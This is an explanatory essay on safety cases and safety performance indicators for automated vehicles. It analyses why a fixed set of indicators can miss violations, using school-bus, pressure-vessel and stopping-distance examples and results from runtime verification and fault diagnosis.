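# Why a fixed set of safety indicators misses some violations, and what coverage can be guaranteed

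## Safety claims, indicators and missed violations

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. Developers of automated vehicles increasingly write one before they put vehicles on public roads. Once the vehicles are in service, developers need to notice if part of the argument turns out to be false, and they usually do this by attaching indicators to it. An indicator is a measured quantity with a threshold. When the quantity crosses the threshold, the operator takes the corresponding statement in the argument to be false. However, a statement can also be false when no indicator has crossed its threshold. It is much harder to determine how often this happens, and whether anyone can guarantee a limit on it, than to determine whether an alarm is correct.

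### Safety cases

Safety cases are older than automated driving. British rules on major accident hazards required chemical sites to produce them from 1989 (Wagner and Carlan, 2024, *The Open Autonomy Safety Case Framework*). New British systems in defence, nuclear power and rail also need a safety case before approval (Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, *Safety Cases*).

Engineers usually draw the argument as a tree. The root is the top claim, for instance that the automated driver is safe enough for the conditions in which it will operate. Each claim is broken into sub-claims, with a stated reason why they together support it, until the claims rest directly on evidence such as test results or inspections. A claim here is a statement that can be true or false of the system in operation. A violation is a situation during operation in which a claim is false, even if nobody is harmed or notices.

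Wagner and Carlan describe the arguments in such a tree as usually inductive, meaning that the premises support the conclusion without guaranteeing it. In *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators*, Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues (2024) list ways such an argument can fail: the evidence at the bottom may be weak, the breakdown into sub-claims may leave something out, or an assumption made at design time may stop holding when the environment changes. They add that claims low in the tree fail more often but with milder results, because other safety mechanisms and margins keep most component faults from causing crashes.

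Safety cases traditionally stayed the same after approval, and Ewen Denney described them as "a static thing" in NASA's *New Tool for Developing Safety Assurance Cases* (2020). In *Dynamic Safety Cases for Through-Life Safety Assurance* (2015), Denney, Ganesh Pai and Ibrahim Habli had proposed connecting the safety argument to operating data and revising it as the data come in. One rule for revising it would remove a branch of the argument when traffic density exceeds the level assumed in that branch. Another would send an engineer to re-inspect the evidence when confidence in a claim drops too low.

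Safety performance indicators came from aviation, where airlines and other operators had long tracked them as part of managing safety. UL 4600, which UL published as *Standard for Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2020), combined them with safety cases by requiring a safety case and indicators tied to its claims. Buysse, Tloul and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Dynamic Safety Cases for Cobots*, still found few practical applications of dynamic safety cases.

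### Safety performance indicators

UL 4600 calls its indicators safety performance indicators, or SPIs. Philip Koopman, a principal contributor to the standard, worked out the current definition with Aaron Kane. An SPI is a metric, "supported by evidence", whose comparison with a threshold serves to "condition a claim in a safety case". Koopman and Kane (2021), in *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)*, go through the parts:

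- The metric is a value such as incidents per million kilometres, and it has to come from measurement. A theoretical calculation does not qualify.
- The threshold says how good the value must be. That a camera misses 1% of objects is no SPI, because whether 1% is acceptable depends on the other sensors and on where the vehicle drives.
- The claim is what the comparison bears on. If the comparison comes out true, it supports the claim; if false, the claim is falsified.

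A metric that lacks a threshold or a safety claim is an ordinary performance indicator. For example, smooth cornering matters to passengers but may be unrelated to crashes.

The International Civil Aviation Organization defines an indicator more loosely, as a data-based parameter for monitoring and assessing safety performance, and does not require it to be linked to a claim. *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (Denney and Pai, 2024) adds a third element to the indicator, exposure, which is the length of time or number of events over which the metric is measured.

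Exposure matters because some claims are about rates. Koopman and Kane give the example of a fleet with a budget of one incident of some type per 100 million kilometres. A single incident may be the one the budget allows, and only the history of the whole fleet shows whether there are too many. Such a claim is violated during any stretch of operation in which the true rate exceeds the budget. Other claims are about what the vehicle does every time, and one counterexample refutes them.

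### Leading and lagging indicators

Lagging indicators count losses and incidents that have happened, while leading indicators are meant to warn before a loss. Wagner and Carlan class fatalities, other crashes, traffic-rule violations and near hits as lagging indicators and attach them to claims high in the tree. They class sensor malfunctions and perception failure rates as leading indicators and attach them to claims lower down. Ratiu and colleagues report that lagging indicators alone do not satisfy UL 4600.

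The distinction between leading and lagging indicators varies by field. *Measuring Safety Performance* (2013), a guide for aviation companies, counts unstabilised approaches (landings in which the aircraft has not settled on the right speed and path) as lagging, since each is an event that has already occurred. Ratiu and colleagues count unexpected activations of a fail-safe as leading, since they tend to come before a loss. The aviation guide also says that nobody should call an event a precursor to accidents without a demonstrable correlation between the two. Until someone has compared an indicator's predictions with later incidents, engineers can only hope that it is leading.

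Denney and Pai give a worked example, with invented figures, in which the two kinds give different results. An aircraft taxis autonomously, using a neural network to find the runway centreline. A safety mechanism should switch the network off when its position estimate goes wrong, and the indicator for that mechanism allows two failures in ten taxi operations. To free the runway sooner, the operators let the network run for longer, and four failures occur in ten operations. The estimated probability that the aircraft runs off the side of the runway rises by half, from about 1.6 to 2.4 in 100,000, though the official risk category stays at "low". When the operators also delay emergency braking, the estimate reaches about 24 in 100,000, which is above the approved limit, but there may still have been no overruns. An operator who counted only overruns would then see nothing wrong, even though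 the top claim, that the risk is within its approved limit, would be false.

### A school bus with its signals on

A smaller example, also invented, makes the gap easier to see. Automated vehicles have driven past stopped school buses, but the details below come from no actual case. The claim is that *the vehicle stays stopped for a school bus with active signals*. The operator attaches one indicator to it, *a near-collision beside a detected school bus*, with a threshold of zero. The vehicle's own software detects the bus. The indicator would also be triggered by a near-collision beside a bus parked with its signals off, when the claim does not apply. So suppose a reviewer checks each recorded near-collision and lets the alarm stand only if the signals were on and the vehicle was moving past.

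Here are four ways for the claim to be false.

| Violation | Bus detected | Signals detected | Near-collision | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-collision: the vehicle drives past and narrowly misses a child | yes | yes | yes | **yes** |
| Clean pass: the vehicle drives past with no one near | yes | yes | no | no |
| Bus not recognised: the software takes the bus for a lorry, and a child jumps back | no | no | yes | no |
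| Signals hidden: glare hides the lights from the sensors, and the vehicle passes with no one near | yes | no | no | no |

Only the first case raises the alarm. The third is as dangerous, but its near-collision is recorded as happening beside a lorry. This indicator does not distinguish the second case from the fourth, though catching them would require different changes. Adding the indicator *the vehicle passes a bus whose active signals it has detected* would catch the clean pass but not the case with hidden signals, because it relies on the same sensors that failed to detect them.

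### Under-approximation, over-approximation and coverage

Take all the situations that the vehicle could meet in operation. Let $V$ be the set of those in which the claim is false, and let $A_1, \dots, A_k$ be the sets in which indicators 1 to $k$ raise an alarm. A miss is a violation during which no indicator raises an alarm, so the misses are

$$M = V \setminus (A_1 \cup \dots \cup A_k).$$

Let $A$ be the union of the alarm sets. If $A$ lies inside $V$, the indicators under-approximate the violations, so every alarm is right but some violations may be missed. If $A$ contains all of $V$, the indicators over-approximate the violations, so none are missed but some alarms may be false. Either property is trivial to get by itself, because an indicator that never goes off under-approximates any set of violations and one that always goes off over-approximates it. Real indicators may have neither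 property, and the school-bus indicator would have neither without its reviewer.

SPIs are under-approximations by definition, because a crossed threshold means the claim is false, but an uncrossed one doesn't show whether it is true or false. Adding another correct indicator can shrink $M$ but never enlarge it. The definition does not guarantee that $M$ will become empty, and Ratiu and colleagues record the objection that no set of SPIs is sufficient in an open world.

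The size of the gap needs a probability. Violation coverage is the probability that at least one indicator raises an alarm, given that a violation occurs:

$$c = P(A \mid V) = \frac{P(A \cap V)}{P(V)}.$$

The miss rate is $1 - c$. Coverage depends on how common the cases in each row of the table are, so it is not necessarily 25% when one row in four raises an alarm. Suppose that 1,000 violations consist of 10 near-collisions, 700 clean passes, 90 unrecognised buses and 200 cases of hidden signals. The first indicator then gives 1% coverage, and adding the second raises it to 71%. The same two indicators would have lower coverage in a town with low sun on its school routes, where hidden signals make up more of the total. Coverage therefore depends on both the indicators and the place of operation. The operator does not have this breakdown. With the first indicator alone, the record contains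 ten alarms and no trace of the other 990 violations, so the operator lacks the total needed to calculate coverage.

Claim coverage has a similar name but is a different quantity. It is the share of claims in the safety case that have at least one indicator. In the example, the only claim has an indicator, so claim coverage is 100% both before and after adding the second indicator. Claim coverage is useful for showing how much of a safety case engineers have annotated, because, as Ratiu and colleagues point out, a real safety case is so large that they can feasibly annotate only some of its claims. But even full claim coverage does not show how many violations the indicators catch.

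The difference decides how much comfort to take from a quiet dashboard. According to *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026), an absence of SPI violations should, intuitively, strengthen confidence in a claim. By how much depends on $c$. If a violation has probability $v$ at each encounter with a bus, and no alarm is ever false, Bayes' rule gives

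$$P(V \mid \text{no alarm}) = \frac{v(1-c)}{1 - vc}.$$

When $v$ and coverage are both 1%, an encounter without an alarm still has a 0.99% chance of being a violation, almost the same as $v$. At 71% coverage, the chance falls to 0.29%. At zero coverage, the absence of an alarm provides no information.

The word "sound" has several meanings in discussions of these sets. In runtime verification, which checks a running program against a formal property, a monitor is sound if its verdicts are never wrong. Its alarms under-approximate the violations, and when it raises no alarm, it may not have reached a verdict. In static analysis, which examines program code without running it, "sound" usually means that the analysis over-approximates the violations so that it misses none. The runtime-verification sense is standard for monitors, and a monitor that raises an alarm for every violation of its property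 is called violation-complete. Wagner and Carlan use "sound" in the logician's sense, for a valid argument whose premises are true.

### What makes a world open

A resistor can fail by breaking the circuit, shorting it, or drifting from its rated value. An engineer can list these failures and check that each has a test. The list might omit something, but it is short, follows from how the part is built, and does not grow when the part is used in another city.

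A street is an open world, meaning an environment whose relevant situations cannot all be listed in advance and may change during operation. For example, a school district may buy buses with a new arrangement of lights, or a hedge may grow until it hides a stop arm that was visible in spring. The school-bus claim is still precise, because a person shown any one situation in full can say whether the vehicle stayed stopped. But nobody can list beforehand all the ways the vehicle might fail to stay stopped, so nobody can check that each has an indicator.

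An unlisted situation need not be a complete surprise, though. In *Dynamic Reasoning for Safety Assurance*, a set of slides that draws on the 2015 work, Habli observes that accidents are rarely total surprises according to almost all theories of safety. The information usually existed, but it was hard to find, complicated to analyse or low on someone's list of priorities.

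## The argument that no set of indicators is sufficient

Ratiu and colleagues reached their objection by first writing out the argument for using indicators. UL 4600 requires SPIs, but they found that the published examples often don't explain how an SPI contributes to safety. They therefore drew up a second safety argument, about the indicators themselves. Its top goal is that the operator uses SPIs to keep the main safety case valid for the whole life of the product. Its subgoals cover defining the indicators, collecting and analysing their alarms, and responding to them. They then picked the goals they thought most uncertain and wrote challenge claims against them, which are statements that would undermine a goal if they were true.

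### The four challenge claims about coverage

Ratiu and colleagues give two reasons why a set of SPIs may cover too little. One is that an SPI is only an "under-specified estimate of a claim's negation". The near-collision indicator for the school bus, for example, keeps only one of the four listed ways its claim can be false. *Outcome Logic* (2023), a paper on proving programs correct or incorrect, describes a similar step in program analysis, where an analyst under-approximates the possible results by dropping some of the alternatives in an "or" statement.

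The other reason is that a real safety case is too large for engineers to attach indicators to every claim.

Four of their eleven challenge claims, CC1 to CC4, concern the choice of indicators. The table quotes the conclusions because their exact wording matters.

| | Goal under challenge | Reason | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| CC1 | The indicators are sufficient to address the safety case's potential gaps | Complex system, open world, changing environment | "no set of SPIs can sufficiently detect validity violations of the safety case" |
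| CC2 | Lagging indicators capture all violations of claims about the whole vehicle | SPIs under-approximate violations | There may be "unacceptably many violations of claims that are not covered by their corresponding SPIs" |
| CC3 | Leading indicators predict losses early enough for a reaction | Changing environment, complex system | The predictive power of the chosen leading SPIs "cannot be guaranteed a priori to be sufficient" |
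| CC4 | Indicators cover all important parts of the safety case | Size of the safety case | "not all argument legs" (branches) can be "sufficiently covered with SPIs" |

Only CC1 is about every possible set of indicators. CC2 is about what may happen with the indicators an operator has. CC3 is about what anyone can guarantee in advance. Leading indicators could predict every loss even without such a guarantee. CC4 is mostly about claim coverage.

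Ratiu and colleagues describe their paper as initial work and do not present any of the four challenge claims as proven. They propose using further indicators, which monitor the first ones, to look for evidence that a challenge claim is true. For example, a crash that no lower-level alarm preceded would count as evidence for CC1.

### The argument in numbered steps

The paper does not spell out how its reasons lead to CC1. One way to fill in the steps is this:

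1. When an indicator raises an alarm, its claim is false.
2. Each indicator stays silent during some violations of its claim.
3. Engineers can attach indicators to only some of the claims.
4. The system is complex and its environment is open and changing, so nobody can list every way in which a claim might become false.
5. Therefore, any set of indicators that engineers choose misses some violation.
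6. It may miss unacceptably many.
7. Therefore, no set of indicators can ever be sufficient.

Steps 1 to 4 are premises, and steps 5 to 7 are three different conclusions. Step 5 is true of a given set if it misses even one violation. Step 6 depends on how many violations the set misses, and step 7 rules out every set that anyone could build.

Step 6 is the easiest to accept because it only describes a possibility. Even an indicator that never goes off satisfies premise 1, so the definition of an SPI alone does not limit the number of misses. Steps 5 and 7 need more support.

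### Combining indicators

If premise 1 holds for each indicator, it also holds for all of them together. Let $V$ be the set of situations in which at least one claim is false, and suppose that every alarm set $A_i$ lies inside $V$. Any situation in the union of the alarm sets belongs to at least one $A_i$, and so it belongs to $V$:

$$A_i \subseteq V \text{ for every } i \quad\Rightarrow\quad A_1 \cup \dots \cup A_k \subseteq V.$$

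Engineers can therefore keep adding correct indicators and will still have an under-approximation. But an under-approximation can be exact, and premise 2 does not carry over from each indicator to their union. Suppose a lift has a front door and a rear door, and the claim is that both stay closed while it moves. A switch on either door misses every violation in which only the other door is open, but if both switches work, together they miss none.

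Step 5 thus needs a further premise, that at least one violation lies outside all the alarm sets. Limited sensing can make this premise true. If every available measurement is the same for the bus whose signals are hidden by glare and for a parked bus whose signals are off, an indicator must raise an alarm for both or for neither. Premise 1 forbids an alarm for the parked bus, so every correct indicator based on those measurements misses the hidden signals. This argument is valid, and it also holds in a small, closed world. However, it depends on which measurements are available, and the two buses might be distinguishable with a roadside camera.

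Premise 4 alone does not supply the missing step. For example, a closed vessel has a pressure gauge, and the claim is that *the pressure in the vessel stays at or below 10 bar*. The indicator raises an alarm when the gauge shows more than 10 bar. Excess pressure might come from a blocked outlet, a fire outside or the wrong chemical in the feed, and nobody can list every cause. But if the gauge is exact, reads continuously and never fails, the indicator catches every violation whatever the cause. Its alarm set equals $V$, so premise 2 is false for this indicator.

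The example works because the claim is about the quantity that the gauge measures. If the claim were that *the vessel does not injure anyone*, the same gauge would miss a burn from the hot outer wall. The example does not refute CC1, because Ratiu and colleagues base CC1 on complexity and an open world, which a street has and the vessel lacks. But it does show that CC1 cannot follow from the definition of an indicator, or merely from the impossibility of listing causes.

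The vessel example also shows how much premise 3 depends on which claims matter. Suppose the vessel's safety case has 50 claims, about welds, valves, inspections and so on, and only the pressure claim has an indicator. Claim coverage is 2%, while violation coverage for the pressure claim is 100%. If someone fits the wrong valve and the pressure stays normal, a lower-level claim is false but no alarm sounds. An operator who cares only about excess pressure has missed nothing so far, but one who wants to know about the valve before the pressure rises has missed a violation.

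### "Every set misses something" and "something escapes every set"

Write $A_S$ for the situations in which a set of indicators $S$ raises at least one alarm. Step 5 can then be written as

$$\text{for every } S \text{ there is a } v \in V \text{ such that } v \notin A_S.$$

People can easily slide from this to a stronger statement, with the quantifiers in the opposite order:

$$\text{there is a } v \in V \text{ such that, for every } S,\ v \notin A_S.$$

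The stronger statement, that one violation escapes every set of indicators, implies the weaker one, that every set misses some violation. The reverse does not follow, because each set may miss a different violation. Similarly, for every whole number there is a larger one, but no whole number is larger than all the others. Suppose a school district buys buses with a new arrangement of lights, engineers add an indicator for it, and another district then buys buses with yet another arrangement. Each set so far has missed some arrangement, but a later set can include an indicator for it.

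The stronger statement requires a violation that no possible indicator could catch, so adding indicators would not help with it. If only the weaker statement is true, engineers can catch each violation once they know about it, though they will never catch them all. Ratiu and colleagues include updating the indicators among the operator's responses, which would make little sense if they thought no indicator could catch any of the important missed violations. They do doubt how much updating helps, since an updated set "might not sufficiently increase the validation power for the safety case".

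### How many misses are too many

Even if every set misses something, the share of violations it misses can be very small. Suppose one indicator catches half of all violations, a second catches half of the remainder, and so on without end. Every finite set then misses some violations, but the first ten indicators together miss less than 0.1% of them. Step 7 does not follow from step 5, because "sufficient" rarely means catching every violation.

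To say that there are too many misses, someone has to set a limit. Let $N$ be the number of violations in a year, $c$ the coverage, and $m$ the largest number of missed violations that the operator can accept. The indicators are sufficient in that year if

$$N(1-c) \le m.$$

The two school-bus indicators from earlier had 71% coverage. With 1,000 violations, they would miss 290, and the operator would need 95% coverage to stay within a limit of 50. If better driving software cut violations to 150 without changing their mix, the same two indicators would miss about 44 and be sufficient. Whether a set of indicators is sufficient therefore depends on the vehicle as well as the indicators. A more careful limit would also give near-collisions more weight than passes with nobody nearby.

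Reaching step 7 would require showing that every set of indicators engineers could build misses more than $m$ violations. The four premises contain no numbers from which to derive this. An open and changing environment can, however, leave an operator unsure of $c$. The operator might measure 95% coverage this year and have no assurance that it will be 95% next year, after the buses, the hedges and the software have changed. The indicators might still be sufficient next year, but nobody could show it beforehand. This is close to CC3's claim about leading indicators, and it is a more defensible reading of CC1 than the literal one.

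### When an alarm is false

Premise 1 follows from the definition of an SPI, but many real indicators do not satisfy it. Suppose the vessel's gauge can be wrong by up to 0.2 bar in either direction. No alarm threshold on this gauge can then rule out both false alarms and misses. A threshold of 10.2 bar prevents false alarms, but the indicator can miss true pressures between 10 and 10.4 bar. Lowering the threshold to 9.8 bar prevents misses but allows false alarms at true pressures between 9.6 and 10 bar.

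Chance can also cause false alarms when an indicator counts events over a limited exposure. In the taxiing example, Denney and Pai start from 32 invented tests in which the mechanism for switching off the neural network worked 24 times (75%). Their indicator then allows at most two failures in ten operations. If the mechanism still works exactly 75% of the time and failures are independent, the binomial distribution gives a 47% chance of three or more failures in ten, which an operator could mistake for proof that the mechanism had become worse. Denney and Pai deliberately set the limit for a better rate, about 83%, but even at that rate the chance is about 25%. When four failures occur in their example, they lower the mechanism's estimated reliability from 75% to about 71% rather than declare it broken.

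*A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* goes further by treating every alarm as evidence that lowers confidence in a claim. Its example is software that detects traffic cones in simulated construction zones. In tests before deployment, the software detected 2,334 cones and missed 106. In the simulation, a video frame counts as a violation if the software misses at least half of the cones within a set distance. Software that detects 95% of cones will sometimes miss the only cone in a frame, so a single violation cannot refute a claim about its average performance.

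The method turns each run of ten frames into degrees of belief, disbelief and uncertainty that add up to 1. Ten frames without a violation give 0.83 belief and 0.17 uncertainty. If three of the ten frames have violations, belief drops to 0.58 and disbelief rises to 0.25. The method then combines these numbers with the earlier confidence in the claim, so confidence grows slowly when there are no violations and falls quickly when there are.

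Premise 1 is even harder to defend for leading indicators. An unexpected activation of a fail-safe may come before a loss, but it may also mean that the fail-safe worked as intended and the vehicle was safe throughout. Whether the alarm is false depends on the claim. A second activation in the same year refutes the claim that the fail-safe activates no more than once a year, but it is only a reason to doubt the claim that the vehicle is safe enough.

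Engineers who accept more false alarms can lower their thresholds and miss fewer violations, or even none. In *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction*, Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2021) call a warning system $\epsilon$-safe if it warns in at least a share $1-\epsilon$ of unsafe situations. A system that always warns covers every violation, including kinds nobody anticipated. As Luo, Zhao and colleagues point out, it is $\epsilon$-safe for every $\epsilon$ but useless, so they also measure the false positive rate, which is the share of safe situations in which the system warns. For a system that always warns, this rate is 100%.

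The constant alarm is not an SPI, because it goes off even when the claim is true. It therefore does not refute CC1, which is about SPIs, but it does disprove the broader idea that no monitor can catch every violation in an open world. A useful definition of sufficiency must set one limit on misses and another on false alarms. The limit on false alarms gets harder to meet as the set grows. If 100 independent indicators each have a 1% chance of a false alarm on a given day, at least one will raise a false alarm on about 63% of days.

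### Indicators on detailed sub-claims

Like Ratiu and colleagues, Diaz and Woon (2022), in *DRSPI*, assume an open world in which rare situations present automated vehicles with a virtually endless supply of problems, but they are much more hopeful. They propose placing SPIs on sufficiently detailed sub-claims and calculating them while the vehicle is driving. A violated sub-claim would then show up before any harm occurred, and the vehicle could infer that it had met an unforeseen situation. Each SPI comes with at least one mechanism for adjusting the vehicle's performance in response.

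The best argument for this view is that a vehicle has far fewer functions than situations it might meet. In all of them, it must detect objects, predict their movements, choose a path and keep control. If it meets a bus with a new arrangement of lights that nobody listed, the software might keep switching its classification between bus and lorry. An indicator on the sub-claim that classifications are stable would then raise an alarm, perhaps long before a child steps into the road. The pressure gauge worked the same way, by measuring an effect that many unlisted causes shared. The view also fits Habli's observation that accidents are rarely total surprises.

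Laxman, Jiby and colleagues (2025), in *From Uncertainty Representation to Safety Performance Monitoring for Operational Safety Assurance*, take the same position and add a method for choosing the indicators. They apply it to a driving function for construction zones and arrive at four:

- how often the vehicle first detects an object too late, judged by the time left before a collision
- how often the output of its steering and speed controller reaches the upper limit
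- how often that output reaches the lower limit
- how often emergency braking starts without the software having identified the scenario.

The last one needs no list of unidentified scenarios, because it checks for a reaction the vehicle might have to any of them.

For this approach to catch every violation of the top claim, the argument tree has to be complete. Let $V_T$ be the situations in which the top claim is false, and $V_1, \dots, V_n$ those in which the sub-claims are false. If the sub-claims together entail the top claim, the top claim cannot be false while all of them are true, so

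$$V_T \subseteq V_1 \cup \dots \cup V_n.$$

If the indicators also miss no violation of any sub-claim, they miss no violation of the top claim. To prevent harm, the alarms must come early enough for a person or the vehicle to respond.

Most safety arguments do not meet the first condition. As Wagner and Carlan noted, their steps are usually inductive, so every sub-claim can be true while the claim above is false. *Assurance 2.0* (2020), a manifesto for a stricter style of safety argument, recommends that every step should eventually be deductive, meaning that the sub-claims entail the claim above. It also describes a way to mark the steps that are still inductive. Engineers add a side claim, labelled "something missing here", which makes the step deductive on paper although no evidence supports it. If $V_R$ is the set of situations in which that side claim is false, then

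$$V_T \subseteq V_1 \cup \dots \cup V_n \cup V_R.$$

Indicators on the $n$ named sub-claims can miss any violation that falls only in $V_R$. To put an indicator on the side claim, engineers would have to measure whatever they had left out. Removing the side claim is also not enough if the premises of the deductive step are false where the vehicle drives. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) lists as a separate source of doubt that a step can be logically valid but unsound in the context of use.

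The second condition, that indicators catch every violation of the sub-claims, raises the original problem again at the level of the sub-claims. The cone indicator could count missed cones because the simulator supplied their true positions. On a real road, software that overlooks a cone leaves no record of the miss, unless another sensor or a person notices. Likewise, an indicator for unstable classifications does not detect the error if the software consistently classifies the bus as a lorry. More detail helps when a fault disturbs something that the vehicle measures. Many faults probably do, but neither paper shows how many.

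More detailed indicators are also weaker evidence about the top claim. Other safety mechanisms can keep the vehicle safe when a sub-claim is false, so an alarm that correctly detects the false sub-claim can still be a false alarm about the vehicle. This is acceptable for an early warning, as long as engineers can handle the number of alarms.

The construction-zone example shows where the assumption of completeness enters. Experts rated the five lowest claims in the tree, and Laxman and colleagues converted the ratings into belief, disbelief and uncertainty. Only claims with uncertainty above 0.2 were considered for indicators, so two claims about the planning software that scored exactly 0.2 received none. The method therefore adds indicators only where experts already know they are unsure, and provides none for claims about which they are confident but wrong. Laxman and colleagues also set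 no values for the indicators' thresholds and leave the collection of field data to future work, so nobody yet knows how many violations the four indicators would catch.

During the analysis, they added a goal that *all possible road situations and construction zone types are identified*, and attached the emergency-braking indicator to it. The indicator can expose an unidentified situation only if the vehicle starts to brake, and a vehicle that mistakes a school bus for a lorry may drive past without braking.

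## What a monitor cannot tell from a finite record

A vehicle that mistakes a school bus for a lorry and drives past it can leave the same record as one that correctly passes a lorry. Even if engineers had listed every way the safety claim about school buses could be false, including this one, a monitor could still miss some violations. Whether it does depends on what the sensors record and on the kind of claim.

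### Situations with the same observations

A monitor is any device or program that uses observations to determine whether to raise an alarm, so a set of indicators is one kind of monitor. Let $O(s)$ be the observations that situation $s$ produces. Suppose $v$ is a violation, $h$ is harmless, and $O(v) = O(h)$. The monitor's output depends only on the observations, so it is the same in both situations. The monitor therefore either misses $v$ or raises a false alarm in $h$.

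The bus with glare over its signals and the parked bus with its signals off were such a pair. In that example, every alarm had to be right, so the monitor had to miss the violation. Without that requirement, engineers can choose which error to accept but cannot avoid both. Randomising doesn't help. A monitor that raises an alarm with probability $a$ on these observations misses $v$ with probability $1-a$ and gives a false alarm in $h$ with probability $a$, so the two error probabilities always add up to 1.

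Noisy sensors produce a milder form of the problem. Let $p_v(o)$ and $p_h(o)$ be the probabilities of reading $o$ in the two situations. For each possible reading, the monitor risks either a miss or a false alarm, so

$$P(\text{miss in } v) + P(\text{false alarm in } h) \;\ge\; \sum_o \min\big(p_v(o),\, p_h(o)\big).$$

The right-hand side is the overlap between the two distributions. If this overlap is 30%, no monitor can bring both error rates below 15%. Better software cannot reduce the overlap, but another sensor or longer observation might.

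### What a set of thresholds can separate

Each indicator reduces its measurement to two values, alarm or no alarm. With $k$ indicators there are at most $2^k$ patterns of alarms, so ten indicators sort everything that can happen on the street into at most 1,024 groups. Several thresholds on one quantity distinguish even fewer cases. With $k$ thresholds on speed there are only $k+1$ patterns, because a speed above one threshold is also above every lower one.

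Anyone who sees only the alarms cannot distinguish between situations that produce the same pattern of alarms. The alarms can therefore identify all the violations, and nothing else, only if no harmless situation produces the same pattern as a violation.

An example is the claim that *the vehicle can stop before the obstacle ahead*. If reaction time is negligible, a vehicle travelling at $u$ m/s and braking at 5 m/s² needs $u^2/10$ metres to stop. One indicator raises an alarm at speeds above 15 m/s, and another at distances to the obstacle below 22.5 m, which is the stopping distance at 15 m/s.

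| Speed alarm | Distance alarm | Claim true, for example | Claim false, for example |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | 10 m/s, 50 m away | never |
| yes | no | 20 m/s, 100 m away | 20 m/s, 30 m away |
| no | yes | 10 m/s, 15 m away | 10 m/s, 5 m away |
| yes | yes | never | 20 m/s, 20 m away |

When only one alarm sounds, the situation may be a violation or harmless. An operator who reacts only when both sound will never react to a harmless situation, but will miss some violations, such as a vehicle doing 20 m/s with 30 m to go. One who reacts to either alarm will catch every violation but will also react to many harmless situations. More thresholds would divide the possible speeds and distances into smaller rectangles, but the boundary between safe and unsafe is a curve, so some rectangles would still contain both safe and unsafe situations.

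However, with exact measurements, a single indicator that raises an alarm when $u^2/10$ exceeds the distance catches every violation and gives no false alarms. The $2^k$ limit therefore does not show that an operator needs many indicators, because two patterns are enough to separate violations from everything else, provided the boundary between them is in the right place.

### Waiting for more events

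Two situations that look the same now may look different a minute later. For example, a rear camera might record the flashing lights that glare had hidden from the front camera. The alarm would come too late to protect a child in the road, but the operator would learn that the claim had been false.

Control engineers have worked out when waiting is enough to detect a fault. Sampath and colleagues introduced the framework in 1995, and *A Note on Fault Diagnosis Algorithms* (Cassez, 2010) restates it. The system is a finite model that moves between states through events. Sensors record only some events, and a fault is an event they do not record. A diagnoser uses the model and the recorded events to detect faults. It must never report a fault in a fault-free run, and it must report every fault within $\Delta$ steps of its occurrence. The system is diagnosable if one fixed $\Delta$ works for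 all runs.

A system fails this test exactly when, for every delay $\Delta$, there are two runs with the same recorded events, one fault-free and the other with a fault at least $\Delta$ steps in the past. In a finite model, this happens when a faulty run and a fault-free run can both loop forever while their records stay identical. *Diagnosability of Fuzzy Discrete Event Systems* calls this an "indeterminate cycle" and describes the classical condition for diagnosability as its absence. *Estimation and Verification of Partially-Observed Discrete-Event Systems* (2019) points out that a long period of uncertainty rules out diagnosis only if it can follow a fault.

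Cassez gives an example with two recorded events, *a* and then *b*. In one version of the system, a gap of more than three time units between them occurs only after a fault, and a shorter gap only without one, so a diagnoser can wait for *b* and check the gap. Changing one number in the model from 3 to 2 makes a gap of 2.7 possible with or without a fault. Nothing that happens afterwards distinguishes the two runs, so no diagnoser can exist for this version.

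Engineers can run this check before deployment, and for models without clocks its running time grows only polynomially with the size of the model. If the system fails the check, they can add a sensor and check again. But the model must contain every fault, because the check does not cover any that they leave out. *Active Fault Isolation for Discrete Event Systems* (2023) also lists two standard assumptions, that the system never comes to a halt and that unrecorded events cannot go on forever without a recorded one. A vehicle that keeps driving after its data logger has crashed violates the second assumption. Researchers are still relaxing the conditions on the record. For example, *Fault Diagnosis and Prognosis in Partially-Observed Discrete Event Systems with Delayed Observations* (2026) allows for late observations.

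### Verdicts that cannot change

Even a monitor that receives every relevant event cannot check every claim. *An Operational Guide to Monitorability* (Aceto, Achilleos and colleagues, 2019) sorts claims by what a monitor can guarantee about them.

A trace is the sequence of events in a run of the system. It is finite if the system stops and infinite if the system runs forever. The monitor reads the events in order, and at any point it may accept the trace, meaning the claim being checked is true of it, or reject the trace, meaning the claim is false. It must reach its verdict after finitely many events. It cannot change its verdict later, so a monitor that rejects the beginning of a trace also rejects every possible continuation.

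A monitor is sound if it never gives a wrong verdict. It is violation-complete if it rejects every trace for which the claim is false, satisfaction-complete if it accepts every trace for which the claim is true, and complete if it does both.

Proposition 1 in the paper is that a monitor can be sound and complete only for a claim that is true of every trace or false of every trace. The proof looks at the empty trace, which is the record before anything has happened:

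1. The empty trace is a finite trace, so the claim is either true or false of it.
2. Suppose the claim is true of it. A complete monitor must then accept the empty trace.
3. Every trace is a continuation of the empty trace. Because verdicts are irrevocable, the monitor has now accepted all of them.
4. The monitor is sound, so the claim is true of every trace.
5. If the claim is false of the empty trace, the same steps with "reject" in place of "accept" show that it is false of every trace.

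The monitor would thus have to decide before the first event, and only trivial claims allow that.

The result covers traces that may be finite or infinite, because the proof counts the empty trace as a possible complete run. The proof no longer works if the system is certain to run forever. A monitor can then confirm or reject the claim that *the first event is a successful self-test* after one event. Aceto and colleagues also note that every claim is monitorable if all traces are finite and the monitor can observe the end. For example, an analyst can wait until a trip is over and then check anything the trip log records.

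An operator wants an alarm for each violation and can manage without a guarantee that the claim will stay true forever. A sound, violation-complete monitor provides those alarms, and many claims have one. Proposition 1 therefore does not show that every set of indicators must miss something.

### "The vehicle never does X"

The monitor for this claim rejects the trace when X happens. Nothing that happens later can undo X, so the verdict is right and final. In every violating trace, X happens after finitely many events, so the monitor catches every violation. It can never accept a trace, though, because X might be the next event.

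Computer scientists call a claim like this a safety property. If a trace violates it, some finite beginning of the trace already guarantees the violation, whatever follows. Aceto and colleagues prove that the safety properties are exactly the claims that have a sound and violation-complete monitor. *Monitorability of ω-regular languages* (2010) likewise states that safety properties suit runtime monitoring because every violation can be detected after finitely many observations.

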